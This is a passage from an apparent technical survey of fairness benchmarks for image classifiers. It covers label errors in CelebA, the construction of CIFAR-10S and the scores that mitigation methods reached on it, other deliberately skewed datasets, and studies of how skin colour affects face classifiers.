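*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with real annotators, on school records instead of images. In an earlier experiment, annotators who had been primed with a bias against male students guessed from students' records whether each would pass an exam. Adriaensen and colleagues scored several mitigation methods against these guesses and against the real exam results, and the methods looked better against the guesses. In CelebA, they found that errors in the "mouth slightly open" label correlate with smiling, high cheekbones and blur. A test that compares smiling and unsmiling people on this task would therefore partly measure the annotators' errors.

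Other image collections have similar problems. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) cites an analysis that found errors in up to 37% of the annotations in MS COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs.

The error rates from the CelebA audit do not separate women from men, so testers have to measure that difference themselves. Adriaensen and colleagues give a formula for the number of images needed to estimate an error rate to within ε with confidence γ:

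n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2ε²)

For a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence, this comes to about 184 images. A margin of five points requires about 740. The formula is conservative, so fewer images are often enough, but a tester needs a separate sample from each cell.

### Labels that mean different things for women and men

In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) sorted 26 CelebA attributes into three categories after looking through examples of each.

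| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled | Big lips, big nose, oval face, pale skin, straight hair, wavy hair |
| Gender-dependent | Arched eyebrows, attractive, bushy eyebrows, pointy nose, receding hairline, young |
| Gender-independent | Bags under eyes, bangs, black hair, blond hair, brown hair, chubby, earrings, eyeglasses, grey hair, hat, high cheekbones, mouth slightly open, narrow eyes, smiling |

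For the gender-dependent attributes, the annotators seem to have applied different standards to women and men. Some men labelled "young" look older than some women labelled "not young". A classifier that applied one standard to both genders would then disagree with the labels for at least one of them, and the measured gap would partly reflect the annotators' double standard. A mitigation method that made the network ignore gender could therefore lower measured accuracy even though it worked as intended.

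A label can be skewed towards one gender without being applied by a double standard. Of the people labelled as wearing earrings, 97% are women, but the label means the same thing for everyone. This skew makes earrings a hard and useful task, whereas the link between gender and "young" distorts the label itself.

With ordinary training, the average equal opportunity difference between women and men was 25.7 points for gender-dependent attributes, 21.5 for inconsistently labelled ones and 16.7 for gender-independent ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a mitigation method that adds computer-generated faces to the training data. When they let it learn separate definitions of each attribute for women and men, instead of a single one, the difference fell from 21.4 to 17.2 points for gender-dependent attributes, but only from 13.9 to 13.1 for gender-independent ones. This pattern would be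 expected if the annotators had used different standards for women and men, although the margins of error are about four points.

The sorting relies on the researchers' own impressions, and for high cheekbones it conflicts with the audit, in which two annotators could not agree. The company may have followed a rule of its own, such as marking cheeks raised by a smile, that the annotators would not have guessed from the attribute's name alone. Its labels for duplicate pictures are fairly consistent, and networks learn them well. In one experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a network reached an average precision of about 95 out of 100 on high cheekbones. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with an attribute above those without it.) A high score is therefore little evidence that a label means what its name suggests.

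### Cells with no images

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, trained networks on all 39 attributes but evaluated only 34. They dropped five o'clock shadow, goatee, moustache, sideburns and necktie from the evaluation because each had at least one empty cell out of four.

Nearly empty cells would also have distorted their scores. They wanted women and men to count equally, so they weighted each image of a woman with the attribute by (M + W) / (2W), where M and W are the numbers of men and women who have it. With 999 men and one woman, her image gets a weight of 500 and counts as much as all the men's images together.

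One image per cell is thus a very weak requirement. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept an attribute only if between 1% and 99% of each gender had it. This rule and two other exclusions left the 26 attributes in the table above. Collecting more photographs would help fill some rare cells, but it would do little for the cell of women with goatees.

### Which CelebA labels to use

Eyeglasses and hats are the only attributes that do well on every criterion. Annotators agree on them, at most 6% of the labels for either attribute are wrong, and the labels mean the same thing for both genders. When the training images are split by gender and label, the smallest group for each attribute is still larger than the group of blond men, with about 2,100 women in glasses and 2,400 women in hats.

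Glasses and hats, however, may be too easy to learn to be useful for comparing mitigation methods. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained networks on images that had either both of two attributes or neither, so either attribute gave the right answer. They then tested the networks on balanced images to see which attribute they had learned better, and repeated the experiment with training images that had exactly one of the two. Gender was easier to learn than every attribute they tested except glasses and hats. Earlier research they cite found that a skew misleads a network only if the sensitive attribute is easier to learn than the task label. Ordinary training on glasses or hats may therefore leave little difference between women and men for a method to reduce.

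Blond hair is a reasonable compromise. It is strongly skewed, with women in 94% of the images given that label, and its labels are better than most. Smiling is less skewed, at 65% women, but has far more images in its smallest cell. With either label, researchers should recheck the test images in the rarest cells. Auditors have less choice, because the product they are testing determines the task, but they can still check the labels.

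### Doubtful labels in recent studies

Many researchers still choose labels that the audit found unreliable. Tan and colleagues, for example, use wavy hair as the task label for CelebA. Ordinary training reached 86.6% accuracy, with a gap of 6.8 points between women and men, and 12 of the 13 mitigation methods changed that gap by no more than one point. Changes that small are hard to interpret when two people disagreed about wavy hair on 30% of the images.

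In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) train networks to predict whether a person is "attractive", a label that CelebA's annotators gave to women 40 percentage points more often than to men. Their method divides a network's internal description of an image into two parts, one for the prediction and one to absorb information about gender. It reduced the demographic parity difference from 52.8 to 18.3 points, but it also lowered average precision from 84.5 to 80.4.

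Some loss was unavoidable, because if the labels differ by 40 points between the groups and the predictions by only 18.3, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 21.7 points. Whether these are errors depends on how much one trusts the labels. Shkabrii and colleagues argue that a model can reproduce biased labels perfectly and still be unfair, which is a good reason to use demographic parity here, since it ignores the labels. But they considered only settings that kept at least 95% of the average precision of ordinary training, so the biased labels still limited how much the method could reduce the difference between the groups' predictions.

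In another experiment, they trained part of a network to predict high cheekbones and reused it to predict "young". Two outsiders could not agree on the first label, and the second appears to follow different standards for women and men.

### Objections to particular tasks

Some tasks are open to objection even if the labels are consistent. Attractiveness has no correct answer, and *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) treats the label as the annotators' subjective and socially constructed judgement. A classifier that is equally accurate for women and men has only learned the annotators' taste equally well for both, which has no clear benefit to anyone. Gender classification is open to the same objections as labelling people's gender from photographs, because the classifier also guesses each person's gender from a photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues illustrate their method with glasses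 as the sensitive attribute to avoid perpetuating stereotypes, though their main experiments use gender.

Researchers usually defend these tasks as test material only. Tan and colleagues, who predict gender on UTKFace and race on FairFace, state that they do so only for academic analysis and do not endorse such uses in practice. This defence is partly fair, because comparing mitigation methods requires a skewed label, whether or not anyone wants the resulting product. But if the label is only test material, researchers could nearly always use "smiling" instead of "attractive" and lose nothing.

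*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes the idea of test material further by inventing a label, "should be hired", which depends on a biased hiring manager's preferences and a job requirement that applicants have a pointy nose. This is clearly not a real product, and the rule behind the label is known exactly. However, the label still inherits the errors in "pointy nose", the least consistent facial attribute in the audit.

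Researchers don't need to defend their choice of task label when a company already sells a classifier for it. Buolamwini and Gebru had to use gender as the task label because the three programs they audited predicted it. Their results gave critics of gender classification evidence they would not otherwise have had.

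## Making skew on purpose: CIFAR-10 in colour and grayscale

In a constructed dataset, the experimenter sets how strongly the task label is linked to the sensitive attribute, unlike in CelebA, where the link between blond hair and gender is fixed and some labels are wrong. A widely used example is CIFAR-10S (the S stands for "skewed"), which Wang and colleagues built for the study that also tested mitigation methods on CelebA. The task label is the object in the picture, and the sensitive attribute is whether the picture is in colour or grayscale. A program makes the grayscale pictures, so the attribute's label is always right.

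The pictures in CIFAR-10S come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes of equal size, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, which its makers withdrew. CIFAR-10 is still in use, and the objections to it are weaker than those to a scraped face dataset because none of its classes is a kind of person. But a tester whose organisation bars data from withdrawn collections should ask whether the rule also covers CIFAR-10S.

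### Building the dataset

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 10,000 test images.

1. Choose five classes to be mostly in colour. The other five will be mostly grayscale.
2. In each mostly-colour class, convert 250 training images to grayscale and leave 4,750 in colour.
3. In each mostly-grayscale class, convert 4,750 and leave 250 in colour.
4. Make two copies of the test set, one in colour and one in grayscale. Run the classifier on each copy separately and ask only which of the ten objects it sees.

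Wang and colleagues have published their code, and using it is the easiest way to get the same five classes.

| Training images | Five mostly-colour classes | Five mostly-grayscale classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5 × 4,750 = 23,750 | 5 × 250 = 1,250 | 25,000 |
| Grayscale | 5 × 250 = 1,250 | 5 × 4,750 = 23,750 | 25,000 |

The two groups are the same size, so a general shortage of one group's pictures cannot explain a difference between them. The cells are very unequal, however, and colour therefore gives away a lot about the class:

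P(mostly-colour class | colour image) = 23,750 / 25,000 = 95%

In the test set the same probability is 50%, because every object appears once in colour and once in grayscale. A network that has learned to rely on the link will make mistakes there.

### The central result

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, in the ordinary way on each of three versions of the training set, then tested each trained network on the colour test images.

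| Training images | Accuracy on colour test images |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | 89.0% |
| All in grayscale | 93.0% |
| All in colour | 95.1% |

The network trained only on grayscale images made 7 errors per hundred colour images, while the network trained on CIFAR-10S made 11. CIFAR-10S contains everything in the grayscale set plus the colours of half the pictures, so it is surprising that the extra information made the network worse.

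A calculation with invented odds shows how this happens. Suppose that cats are a mostly-grayscale class and dogs a mostly-colour one, and that the shapes in a colour picture favour "cat" over "dog" by 10 to 1. In the training data, colour dogs outnumber colour cats by 4,750 to 250, or 19 to 1. A network that correctly combines the shapes with the training frequencies will answer "dog", at odds of 19 to 10. But colour cats and colour dogs are equally common in the test set, so the answer should have been "cat". Accuracy is still 89% because clearer shapes outweigh the skew in other pictures.

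The two other networks make CIFAR-10S useful for judging mitigation methods. The network that learned from shapes and shading alone reached 93.0%, so a method that scores less has not fully undone the damage from the skew. The network that had colour throughout and no skew reached 95.1%. On CelebA, a researcher can measure how much a method raised accuracy on blond men, but not how much the skew had lowered it, because nobody can produce a version of the same photographs without the link between hair and gender.

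The upper reference point is a little too demanding, because half the images in CIFAR-10S have lost their colour and no training method can recover it. A more exact target would be a network trained on a dataset in which half the images in every class are colour and half are grayscale.

### The bias score

Accuracy on the balanced test set is the main measure in this study. Wang and colleagues also report a bias score:

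bias = average over the ten classes of [ max(Gr, Col) / (Gr + Col) − 0.5 ]

Gr is the number of grayscale test images that the network assigns to a class, and Col is the number of colour ones. Both copies of the test set show the same objects, so a network that ignored colour would assign equal numbers of each to every class and score 0. If all the images assigned to each class came from one copy, the score would be 0.5.

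Ordinary training scored 0.074, which means that, on average, 57.4% of the images assigned to a class came from one copy and 42.6% from the other. If the network predicted all ten classes about equally often, it put roughly 5,740 of the 10,000 colour images into the five mostly-colour classes, where only 5,000 belong. At least 740 of its roughly 1,100 errors on colour images therefore followed the skew, putting images from mostly-grayscale classes into mostly-colour ones.

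The score is of little use without accuracy beside it. A program that guessed at random would have a bias close to 0.

The accuracy gap between colour and grayscale is even less informative here. With ordinary training it is only one point, 89.0% against 88.0%, although the skew is extreme. Colour helps the network recognise five classes and hinders it on the other five, and grayscale does the reverse, so the effects roughly cancel in each group's average. A tester has to compare the two groups within each class to see the problem.

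### How mitigation methods scored

All the networks in the next table are based on ResNet-18. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| | Bias | Colour | Grayscale | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.074 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| Oversampling | 0.066 | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training, uniform confusion | 0.101 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial training, gradient reversal | 0.094 | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
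| Reducing Bias Amplification | 0.054 | 89.2% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Twenty labels, corrected for frequency | 0.040 | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Separate classifiers, scores added | 0.004 | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

Oversampling shows the network the rare images more often, so that each cell carries the same weight in training. It raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which is about the size of the margins of error. Repeating 250 pictures 19 times adds no new examples, and a large network can memorise them. Wang and colleagues shifted and mirrored the training pictures at random, as is usual. When they left this out, accuracy with oversampling fell to 79.2%.

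Adversarial training aims to remove the sensitive attribute from a network's internal description of an image. Here, a second program is trained to predict from that description whether the image is in colour, and the network is trained to make the prediction fail. Both versions of this method lost more than four points of accuracy and ended with more bias than ordinary training. A simple classifier could still detect colour from the internal description 78.2% of the time, down from 99.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that information about colour is bound up with information about objects. As evidence, they found that the internal descriptions of a network trained only on colour pictures, which had no skew to learn, still separated colour from grayscale with 82% accuracy. If so, removing the colour information would also damage object recognition.

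Another approach trains the network on twenty labels, such as "colour cat" and "grayscale cat", then divides each probability by how common that label was in training. In the invented example, this cancels the 19-to-1 advantage of colour dogs and restores the 10-to-1 odds in favour of "cat". Without the correction, the twenty-label network reached only 87.3%, below ordinary training. (The published table lists the uncorrected network's bias as 0.844, which must be a misprint because the score cannot exceed 0.5.) Reducing Bias Amplification, an older method, adjusts the answers for the whole test set together until they match a chosen distribution. It is slow and improved on ordinary training by a tenth of a point.

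The best method trains one network with two final layers, one for colour pictures and one for grayscale. Each training picture updates the shared part of the network and only its own group's final layer. For a test picture, the method adds the two layers' scores for each class and picks the highest total. Adding the scores matters, since accuracy was only 88.9% when Wang and colleagues used just the layer that matched the picture. Each layer was trained on few examples of the classes that appear mostly in the other group, and the other layer's scores help make up for this.

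On colour images, this method closed 3.4 points of the 4-point gap between ordinary training and the all-grayscale network, and a little over half the gap between ordinary training and 95.1%. The design of CIFAR-10S may favour the method. The colour layer's skew toward five classes is exactly as strong as the grayscale layer's skew toward the other five, so the two should largely cancel when summed. Few natural datasets have such evenly opposed skews.

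### Other skew levels and other groups

A skew of 95% is high, since the average among CelebA's attributes is 80%. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at other levels of skew. The separate classifiers beat ordinary training at every level, and by more when the skew was stronger.

*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ordinary training at six milder levels of skew. For each class, it compares the share of colour images and the share of grayscale images that the network classifies correctly, and it takes the largest difference as its measure of disparity.

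| Skew within each class | Accuracy | Largest difference in any class |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.2% | 14.1 points |
| 65% | 74.7% | 19.1 points |
| 70% | 74.0% | 26.3 points |
| 75% | 72.6% | 33.9 points |
| 80% | 70.7% | 42.7 points |
| 85% | 68.4% | 52.6 points |

Accuracy fell by less than 7 points between the mildest and the strongest skew while the disparity nearly quadrupled, so someone who tracked only accuracy would have noticed little. Some of the 14-point disparity at the mildest level is probably not caused by skew, since the largest of ten differences is never zero in practice and some objects are harder to recognise without colour.

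The percentages also make strong skews look more alike than they are. The common version of a class outnumbers the rare one by 4 to 1 at 80%, 9 to 1 at 90%, and 19 to 1 at 95%. A study that uses 90% therefore gives its networks quite different incentives from one that uses 95%.

In a further experiment, Moslemi and colleagues kept the skew at 80% and varied how different the two groups looked to the network. When the groups looked the same, the largest difference was zero and accuracy was 86.8%. When they looked most different, the largest difference was 59 points and accuracy was 62.9%. Skew can mislead a network only if the network can distinguish the groups. However, the more heavily altered pictures were probably also harder to recognise.

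Wang and colleagues tried other alterations in place of grayscale, keeping the 95% skew. They cut out the centre of the image, lowered its resolution, or replaced it with a picture of the same kind of object, shrunk to the same size, from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. The table gives mean accuracy.

| | Centre crop | Half resolution | Quarter resolution | ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
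| Ordinary training | 89.2% | 85.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Oversampling | 90.1% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| Twenty labels, corrected | 91.6% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 81.5% |
| Separate classifiers, scores added | 93.0% | 90.2% | 79.9% | 83.5% |

The separate classifiers performed best every time. Oversampling helped with crops, which look much like the originals, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the other three. Wang and colleagues traced the worse result on ImageNet pictures to the five classes in which such pictures were rare, where the network had memorised the few that oversampling repeated.

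The ImageNet version is the most realistic of the four, because its two groups differ in many small ways that no simple formula describes. But it lacks the reference points that make the grayscale version informative. Accuracy at quarter resolution is only 73.7%, but half the test images are badly blurred, and without a network trained on unskewed data it is impossible to tell how much of the loss comes from the skew.

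### Why averages over ten classes come out small

Most fairness measures assume a yes-or-no task. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies them to CIFAR-10S by splitting the task into ten questions (cat or not, ship or not, and so on), calculating each measure for every question, and averaging the results. Its figures for oversampling, in percentage points, show how much the scale differs from that of a face task.

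| | CIFAR-10S | CelebA, blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 2.6 | 33.8 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 10.8 | 43.8 |
| Equalized odds difference | 10.8 | 43.8 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.5 | 14.2 |

Part of this contrast may be real, but much of it is arithmetic. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, it gives a wrong answer to "cat or not" and to "dog or not", and a right answer to the other eight questions. With a share e of the images misclassified, the average error over the ten questions is therefore

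2e / 10 = e / 5

and a network that gets 11% of the pictures wrong has an average error of 2.2%.

The demographic parity difference shrinks for a similar reason. A network that relied only on colour might spread the colour images evenly over the five mostly-colour classes and the grayscale images evenly over the other five. Each mostly-colour class would then receive 20% of the colour images and none of the grayscale ones. The demographic parity difference would be 20 points in every class, and therefore on average. In a two-class face task, a network that relied only on gender would have a difference of 100 points.

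The accuracy gap suffers most, because two effects offset each other. In a class that benefits from colour, the network finds more of the true members among colour images, and it also wrongly adds more outsiders. The figures that Yang, Jiang and colleagues give for oversampling imply that the true positive rates differ by 10.8 points and the false positive rates by 1.8. Only a tenth of the images belong to any one class, so the accuracy gap is

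0.1 × 10.8 − 0.9 × 1.8 ≈ −0.5 points

The equal opportunity difference is calculated only from true members of a class, so the many non-members do not shrink it. However, averaging it across classes hides how large the gap is in the worst class. In *FairDD* (Zhou, Fang and colleagues, 2024), ordinary training at a 90% skew produced an average difference of 33.2 points between colour and grayscale, but 49.7 points in the worst class. A paper on CIFAR-10S should report both the average and the worst-class difference. It should also use unsigned differences, because five classes favour colour and five favour grayscale, so signed differences could cancel out in the average.

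One way to avoid the problem is to reduce the task to two classes. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) does this in a variant called CIFAR-10B, which uses image noise instead of grayscale.

### Scores since 2024

Researchers still use CIFAR-10S, but there is no single result for ordinary training on it. Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (*The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility, and Fairness*, 2024) followed the original recipe with a different network, while Zhou and colleagues and Moslemi and colleagues lowered the skew to 90%.

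| | Skew | Network | Mean accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95% | ResNet-18 | 88.5% | Bias 0.074 |
| Hassanpour and colleagues, basic training | 95% | Wide ResNet | 66.6% | Bias 0.01 |
| Hassanpour and colleagues, improved training | 95% | Wide ResNet | 86.0% | Bias 0.09 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 90% | Small convolutional network | 69.8% | 49.7 points in the worst class |
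| Moslemi and colleagues | 90% | Small convolutional network | 69.7% | 49.0 points in the worst class |

Accuracy is almost 20 points lower in the 2026 study than in the original, even though the skew is milder. The small network must account for most of the difference, and a mitigation method that reaches 75% accuracy on that network may be doing well. The 49.0 points are fewer than the 52.6 that Moslemi and colleagues measured at a skew of 85%, so the two experiments in their paper evidently differ in more than the skew.

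Hassanpour and colleagues studied techniques that help a network do well on new images, such as averaging its parameters over the course of training. Together these raised accuracy by nearly 20 points and bias from 0.01 to 0.09. The basic network's low bias therefore didn't show that it was fair. It got a third of the images wrong, probably mostly for reasons unrelated to colour. The improved network made fewer such errors, and the skew influenced a larger share of those that remained.

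They also trained networks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any single picture. The best of these was 65.4% accurate on colour images and 65.2% on grayscale. It is almost perfectly fair when judged by the accuracy gap, but its bias was 0.15, twice that of Wang and colleagues' ordinary network.

The other two studies concern dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few artificial images per class and tends to make the skew worse. With 50 images per class and one common technique, Zhou and colleagues measured a worst-class difference of 75.1 points and accuracy of 45.0%. Their method, FairDD, reduced the difference to 18.3 points and raised accuracy to 58.8%. In the same setting, Moslemi and colleagues report a difference of 16.7 points and accuracy of 57.9% for a newer method. That difference is 8.7 points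 smaller than the 25.4 they report for FairDD, but only 1.6 points smaller than the figure Zhou and colleagues published.

### Limits

Wang and colleagues concede that the analogy between colour and gender is imperfect in three ways. A picture is either colour or grayscale, while gender is more fluid. A program can detect colour much more easily than gender. And the change from colour to grayscale is linear, meaning each gray value is a fixed weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, whereas no such sum describes how women and men differ in appearance. The ImageNet version addresses the last point, but it still has only two groups, and every method except ordinary training needs to know which group each training picture belongs to. Wang and colleagues leave open what to do when the attribute has no clear categories or when nobody has noticed the skew.

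Another difficulty is that the two groups are not symmetrical. Anyone can turn a colour picture into a grayscale one, but the reverse requires guessing. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a network that uses colour sensibly can become more accurate and fairer at the same time. But it also makes equal accuracy not quite the right target. Even a network free of skew should do slightly better on colour pictures, so the 0.7-point gap that remains under the best method may not be a fault. Because grayscale pictures carry less information, they are more like blurred or badly lit photographs of a poorly served group than like pictures of one gender.

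The asymmetry also allows a trivial solution. Converting all of CIFAR-10S to grayscale yields the all-grayscale training set, and the network trained on that set scored 93.0% on colour images. The conversion takes one line of code, yet it beats the best mitigation method in the study, which scored 92.4%. No such filter can remove gender from a photograph of a face. A method designed for CIFAR-10S could succeed by discarding colour in a less obvious way, and its score would then be weak evidence that it works on other data.

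Researchers can use CIFAR-10S in experiments on methods to show that a technique fails even under easy conditions. Adversarial training, for example, left the network less accurate and more biased than before, even though the attribute was simple, its labels were perfect and both groups had 25,000 pictures. The dataset has no role in auditing a finished product, because misclassifying its grayscale pictures doesn't harm anyone.

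## Other constructed skews, and whether results carry over to people

CIFAR-10S is one of many datasets with a deliberate skew. Some others also add an artificial cue to pictures of digits, objects or animals. Others use face photographs that researchers have selected or edited. These datasets show people, but researchers have less control over them.

| | Task label | Sensitive attribute | Skew |
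|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | Handwritten digit | Background colour | 99% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10B | First or second half of CIFAR-10's classes | Speckled noise or none | 80% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind the bird | 95% |
| Skewed UTKFace | Gender | Race or age, in two groups each | 67%, 75% or 80% |
| CelebA-CF | Blond hair | Sex, which a program changes | Test images only |

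### Coloured digits

MNIST is a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, with about 6,000 training images per digit. Biased MNIST assigns each digit a colour. As described in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022), the background has the digit's assigned colour with probability ρ and one of the other colours with probability 1 − ρ. Zhou and colleagues also use a version that colours the digit instead of the background. In their test set, each digit appears equally often in all ten colours.

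With ten colours, a dataset without skew has a ρ of 10%, but the common levels are 99%, 99.5%, 99.7% and 99.9%, according to *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025). At 99.9%, only about six training pictures of each digit have an unexpected colour, compared with 250 exceptions per class in CIFAR-10S. Failure with so few exceptions is weak evidence that a method will fail on CelebA, where even the cell of blond men has 1,387 images.

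A two-class variant called CI-MNIST lets experimenters set the size of each class, the size of each group and the skew separately. *FairIF* (2022) uses one version in which the classes and groups are equally large, but 85% of the pictures in one class and 15% in the other have a blue background. Experimenters can also remove the skew and shrink one group, to test whether a method still works when that group has few images.

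### Noise in CIFAR-10B

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, by Sangwon Jung and colleagues, gives this recipe for CIFAR-10B:

1. Merge the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into class 0 and the last five into class 1.
2. Add Gaussian noise, a random speckle, to 20% of the images in class 0 and 80% of those in class 1.
3. Alter the contrast of some images, so that this second change accompanies the speckle to a chosen degree, α. At α = 50% the two are unrelated. The usual setting is 80%.
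4. Use 64% of the images for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same skew in each part.

The third step distinguishes CIFAR-10B from a two-class CIFAR-10S. In photographs of people, a sensitive attribute rarely varies alone, as with gender and hair length. Similarly, a network that has learned to ignore the speckle in CIFAR-10B can still use the contrast.

### Waterbirds

To build Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. They pasted the remaining 5% of each onto the other background. In the test set, half the images have a water background and half have a land background.

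In Waterbirds, 76.8% of the training images show landbirds and only 25.9% show water, according to Tan and colleagues. That comes to about 1,110 waterbirds, 56 of them on land, and about 3,680 landbirds, about 185 of them on water. Waterbirds therefore combines a skew with a shortage of one group's pictures. CIFAR-10S avoids the shortage by making the groups equal in size.

### Skewed subsets of faces

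A researcher can also create a skew by choosing which photographs to include. *SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) does this with UTKFace. Gender is the task label, and the sensitive attribute is either race (White or not) or age (under 35 or not). The training set has α times as many men as women in one group and the reverse in the other, with α set to 2, 3 and 4. The validation and test sets are completely balanced.

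The share of the more common gender in each group is α / (1 + α), so these settings give skews of 67%, 75% and 80%. With 5,000 training images per group and α = 4, the training set would have 4,000 images of White men, 1,000 of White women, 1,000 of other men and 4,000 of other women.

With this design, unlike with the full CelebA dataset, an experimenter can draw a subset of the same size with α = 1 and measure how well the network does on similar faces without the skew. But selection discards pictures from UTKFace, which is already small, and it leaves every labelling error in place.

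Other selected face datasets have stronger skews. Sarridis and colleagues describe versions of UTKFace and CelebA with a 90% skew. In bFFHQ, which has about 20,000 training images, most of the women are between 10 and 29 and most of the men are between 40 and 59. The gap between those ranges makes the age groups easier to tell apart than young and old people in an ordinary collection.

### Faces edited to change one trait

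Jung and colleagues edited portraits to test how a classifier would have treated the same person with a different sensitive attribute, which selecting images cannot show. They altered 720 portraits from CelebA and 632 from LFW with InstructPix2Pix, a program that edits a picture according to a written instruction. The instructions were "turn the woman into a man" and the reverse. Five annotators judged whether each edit had changed features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline correctly and left everything else alone. Jung and colleagues kept a pair of pictures only if at least three annotators approved it, which left 230 pairs from CelebA and 144 from LFW.

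Five other annotators checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, they judged that the sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs, and that hair colour and smiles had stayed the same in 96.0% on average. But the editing program tended to remove make-up when it turned women into men, and the annotators were told to accept this. In CelebA, edits of men failed more often than edits of women (80% against 57%), so about two-thirds of the remaining pairs began with a photograph of a woman.

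The classifier's answer should not depend on sex, so the natural measure for such pairs is how often the answer changes. With ordinary training, it changed for 10.3% of the CelebA pairs when the task was detecting blond hair, and for 18.1% of the LFW pairs when the task was detecting smiling.

Counterfactual pairing is a mitigation method that trains a network to make the same prediction for an image and an edited copy of it. On CelebA, it reduced the share of predictions that changed after the edit from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the equalized odds difference between women and men rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. Jung and colleagues suspected that the network had begun to rely on hair length, which the edits mostly preserve. When they edited hair length instead, 20.4% of this network's predictions changed, compared with 15.3% after ordinary training.

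They also proved, under stated assumptions about how the attributes are related, that such a switch limits what the method can achieve. Even if a classifier's predictions do not depend on sex itself, its equalized odds difference can be as large as the effect of a related attribute, such as hair length, on those predictions. Edited faces are therefore useful for testing whether one trait affects a classifier, but they are a poor substitute for comparing groups of real people.

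### Changing the colour of faces

In CIFAR-10S, colour causes errors because the dataset's makers linked it to the object classes. Researchers have separately tested whether skin colour causes errors on faces, by changing the colour and little else.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, most of them at IBM, tested the company's gender classifier in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). It was one of the three classifiers tested in *Gender Shades*. They gathered 1,204 portraits of members of parliament to match that study's benchmark closely. The classifier was right for 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women.

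In these evenly lit portraits, people's skin differed almost entirely in brightness, so Muthukumar and colleagues changed its brightness in two ways. The first method added the same amount to every pixel. The second, which was slower but more realistic, rearranged the brightness values to match another person's skin. The classifier gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male).

| | 212 darker women, lightened | 296 lighter women, darkened |
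|---|---|---|
| Score moved by 0.1 or less, simple shift | 86.6% | 96.3% |
| Score moved by 0.1 or less, realistic change | 76.6% | 92.1% |
| Changed answers, simple shift | 5 corrected | 0 spoiled |
| Changed answers, realistic change | 9 corrected | 2 spoiled |

They conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is slightly too strong. Lightening the skin corrected the classifier's answers for nine of 212 women. If it made no correct answers wrong, it raised accuracy by 4 points, out of a gap of 16. Skin brightness seems to be a minor cause of this classifier's errors, and most of the gap must come from something else.

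Hair length was another possible explanation for the accuracy gap between darker and lighter women. The IBM classifier was right for 75% of darker women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, and 72% of the darker women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter women. By these figures, giving the darker women the lighter women's mix of hair lengths would raise the classifier's accuracy on them by about 4 points. Muthukumar and colleagues then trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, and a gap of 14 to 20 points between darker and lighter women remained. This shows that a gap can arise without hair, though the IBM classifier may still have used it.

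Finally, they searched for the smallest part of each picture that was enough for a simpler network to classify it as female. Lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, often with make-up. The researchers suggest that networks trained on celebrities learn a mostly European face wearing make-up as the standard for a woman. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing those features.

Their experiment also left out hue, which Thong and colleagues later found to reveal additional biases in both datasets and models.

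Face matchers, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, make almost no use of hue. *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia* (Bhatta, Mery and colleagues, 2024) compared the similarity scores of colour pairs with those of the same pairs in grayscale. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97, and grayscale did not consistently raise or lower the scores for Black or White women or men. Matchers trained only on grayscale pictures were nearly as accurate on colour tests as those trained in colour, at 97.33% against 97.43% for one common training method.

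Differences between racial groups in face matching are therefore unlikely to come from hue. Grayscale pictures still show how light or dark the skin is, so the experiment doesn't rule out brightness as a cause. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) examined brightness among African American men. If darker skin caused false matches, pairs of different men with unusually high similarity scores should have had darker skin than typical pairs, but the skin tone ratings were nearly the same. However, almost none of the men had skin in the two lightest of the six categories, so the ratings may have varied too little to show an effect.

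### The case for constructed datasets

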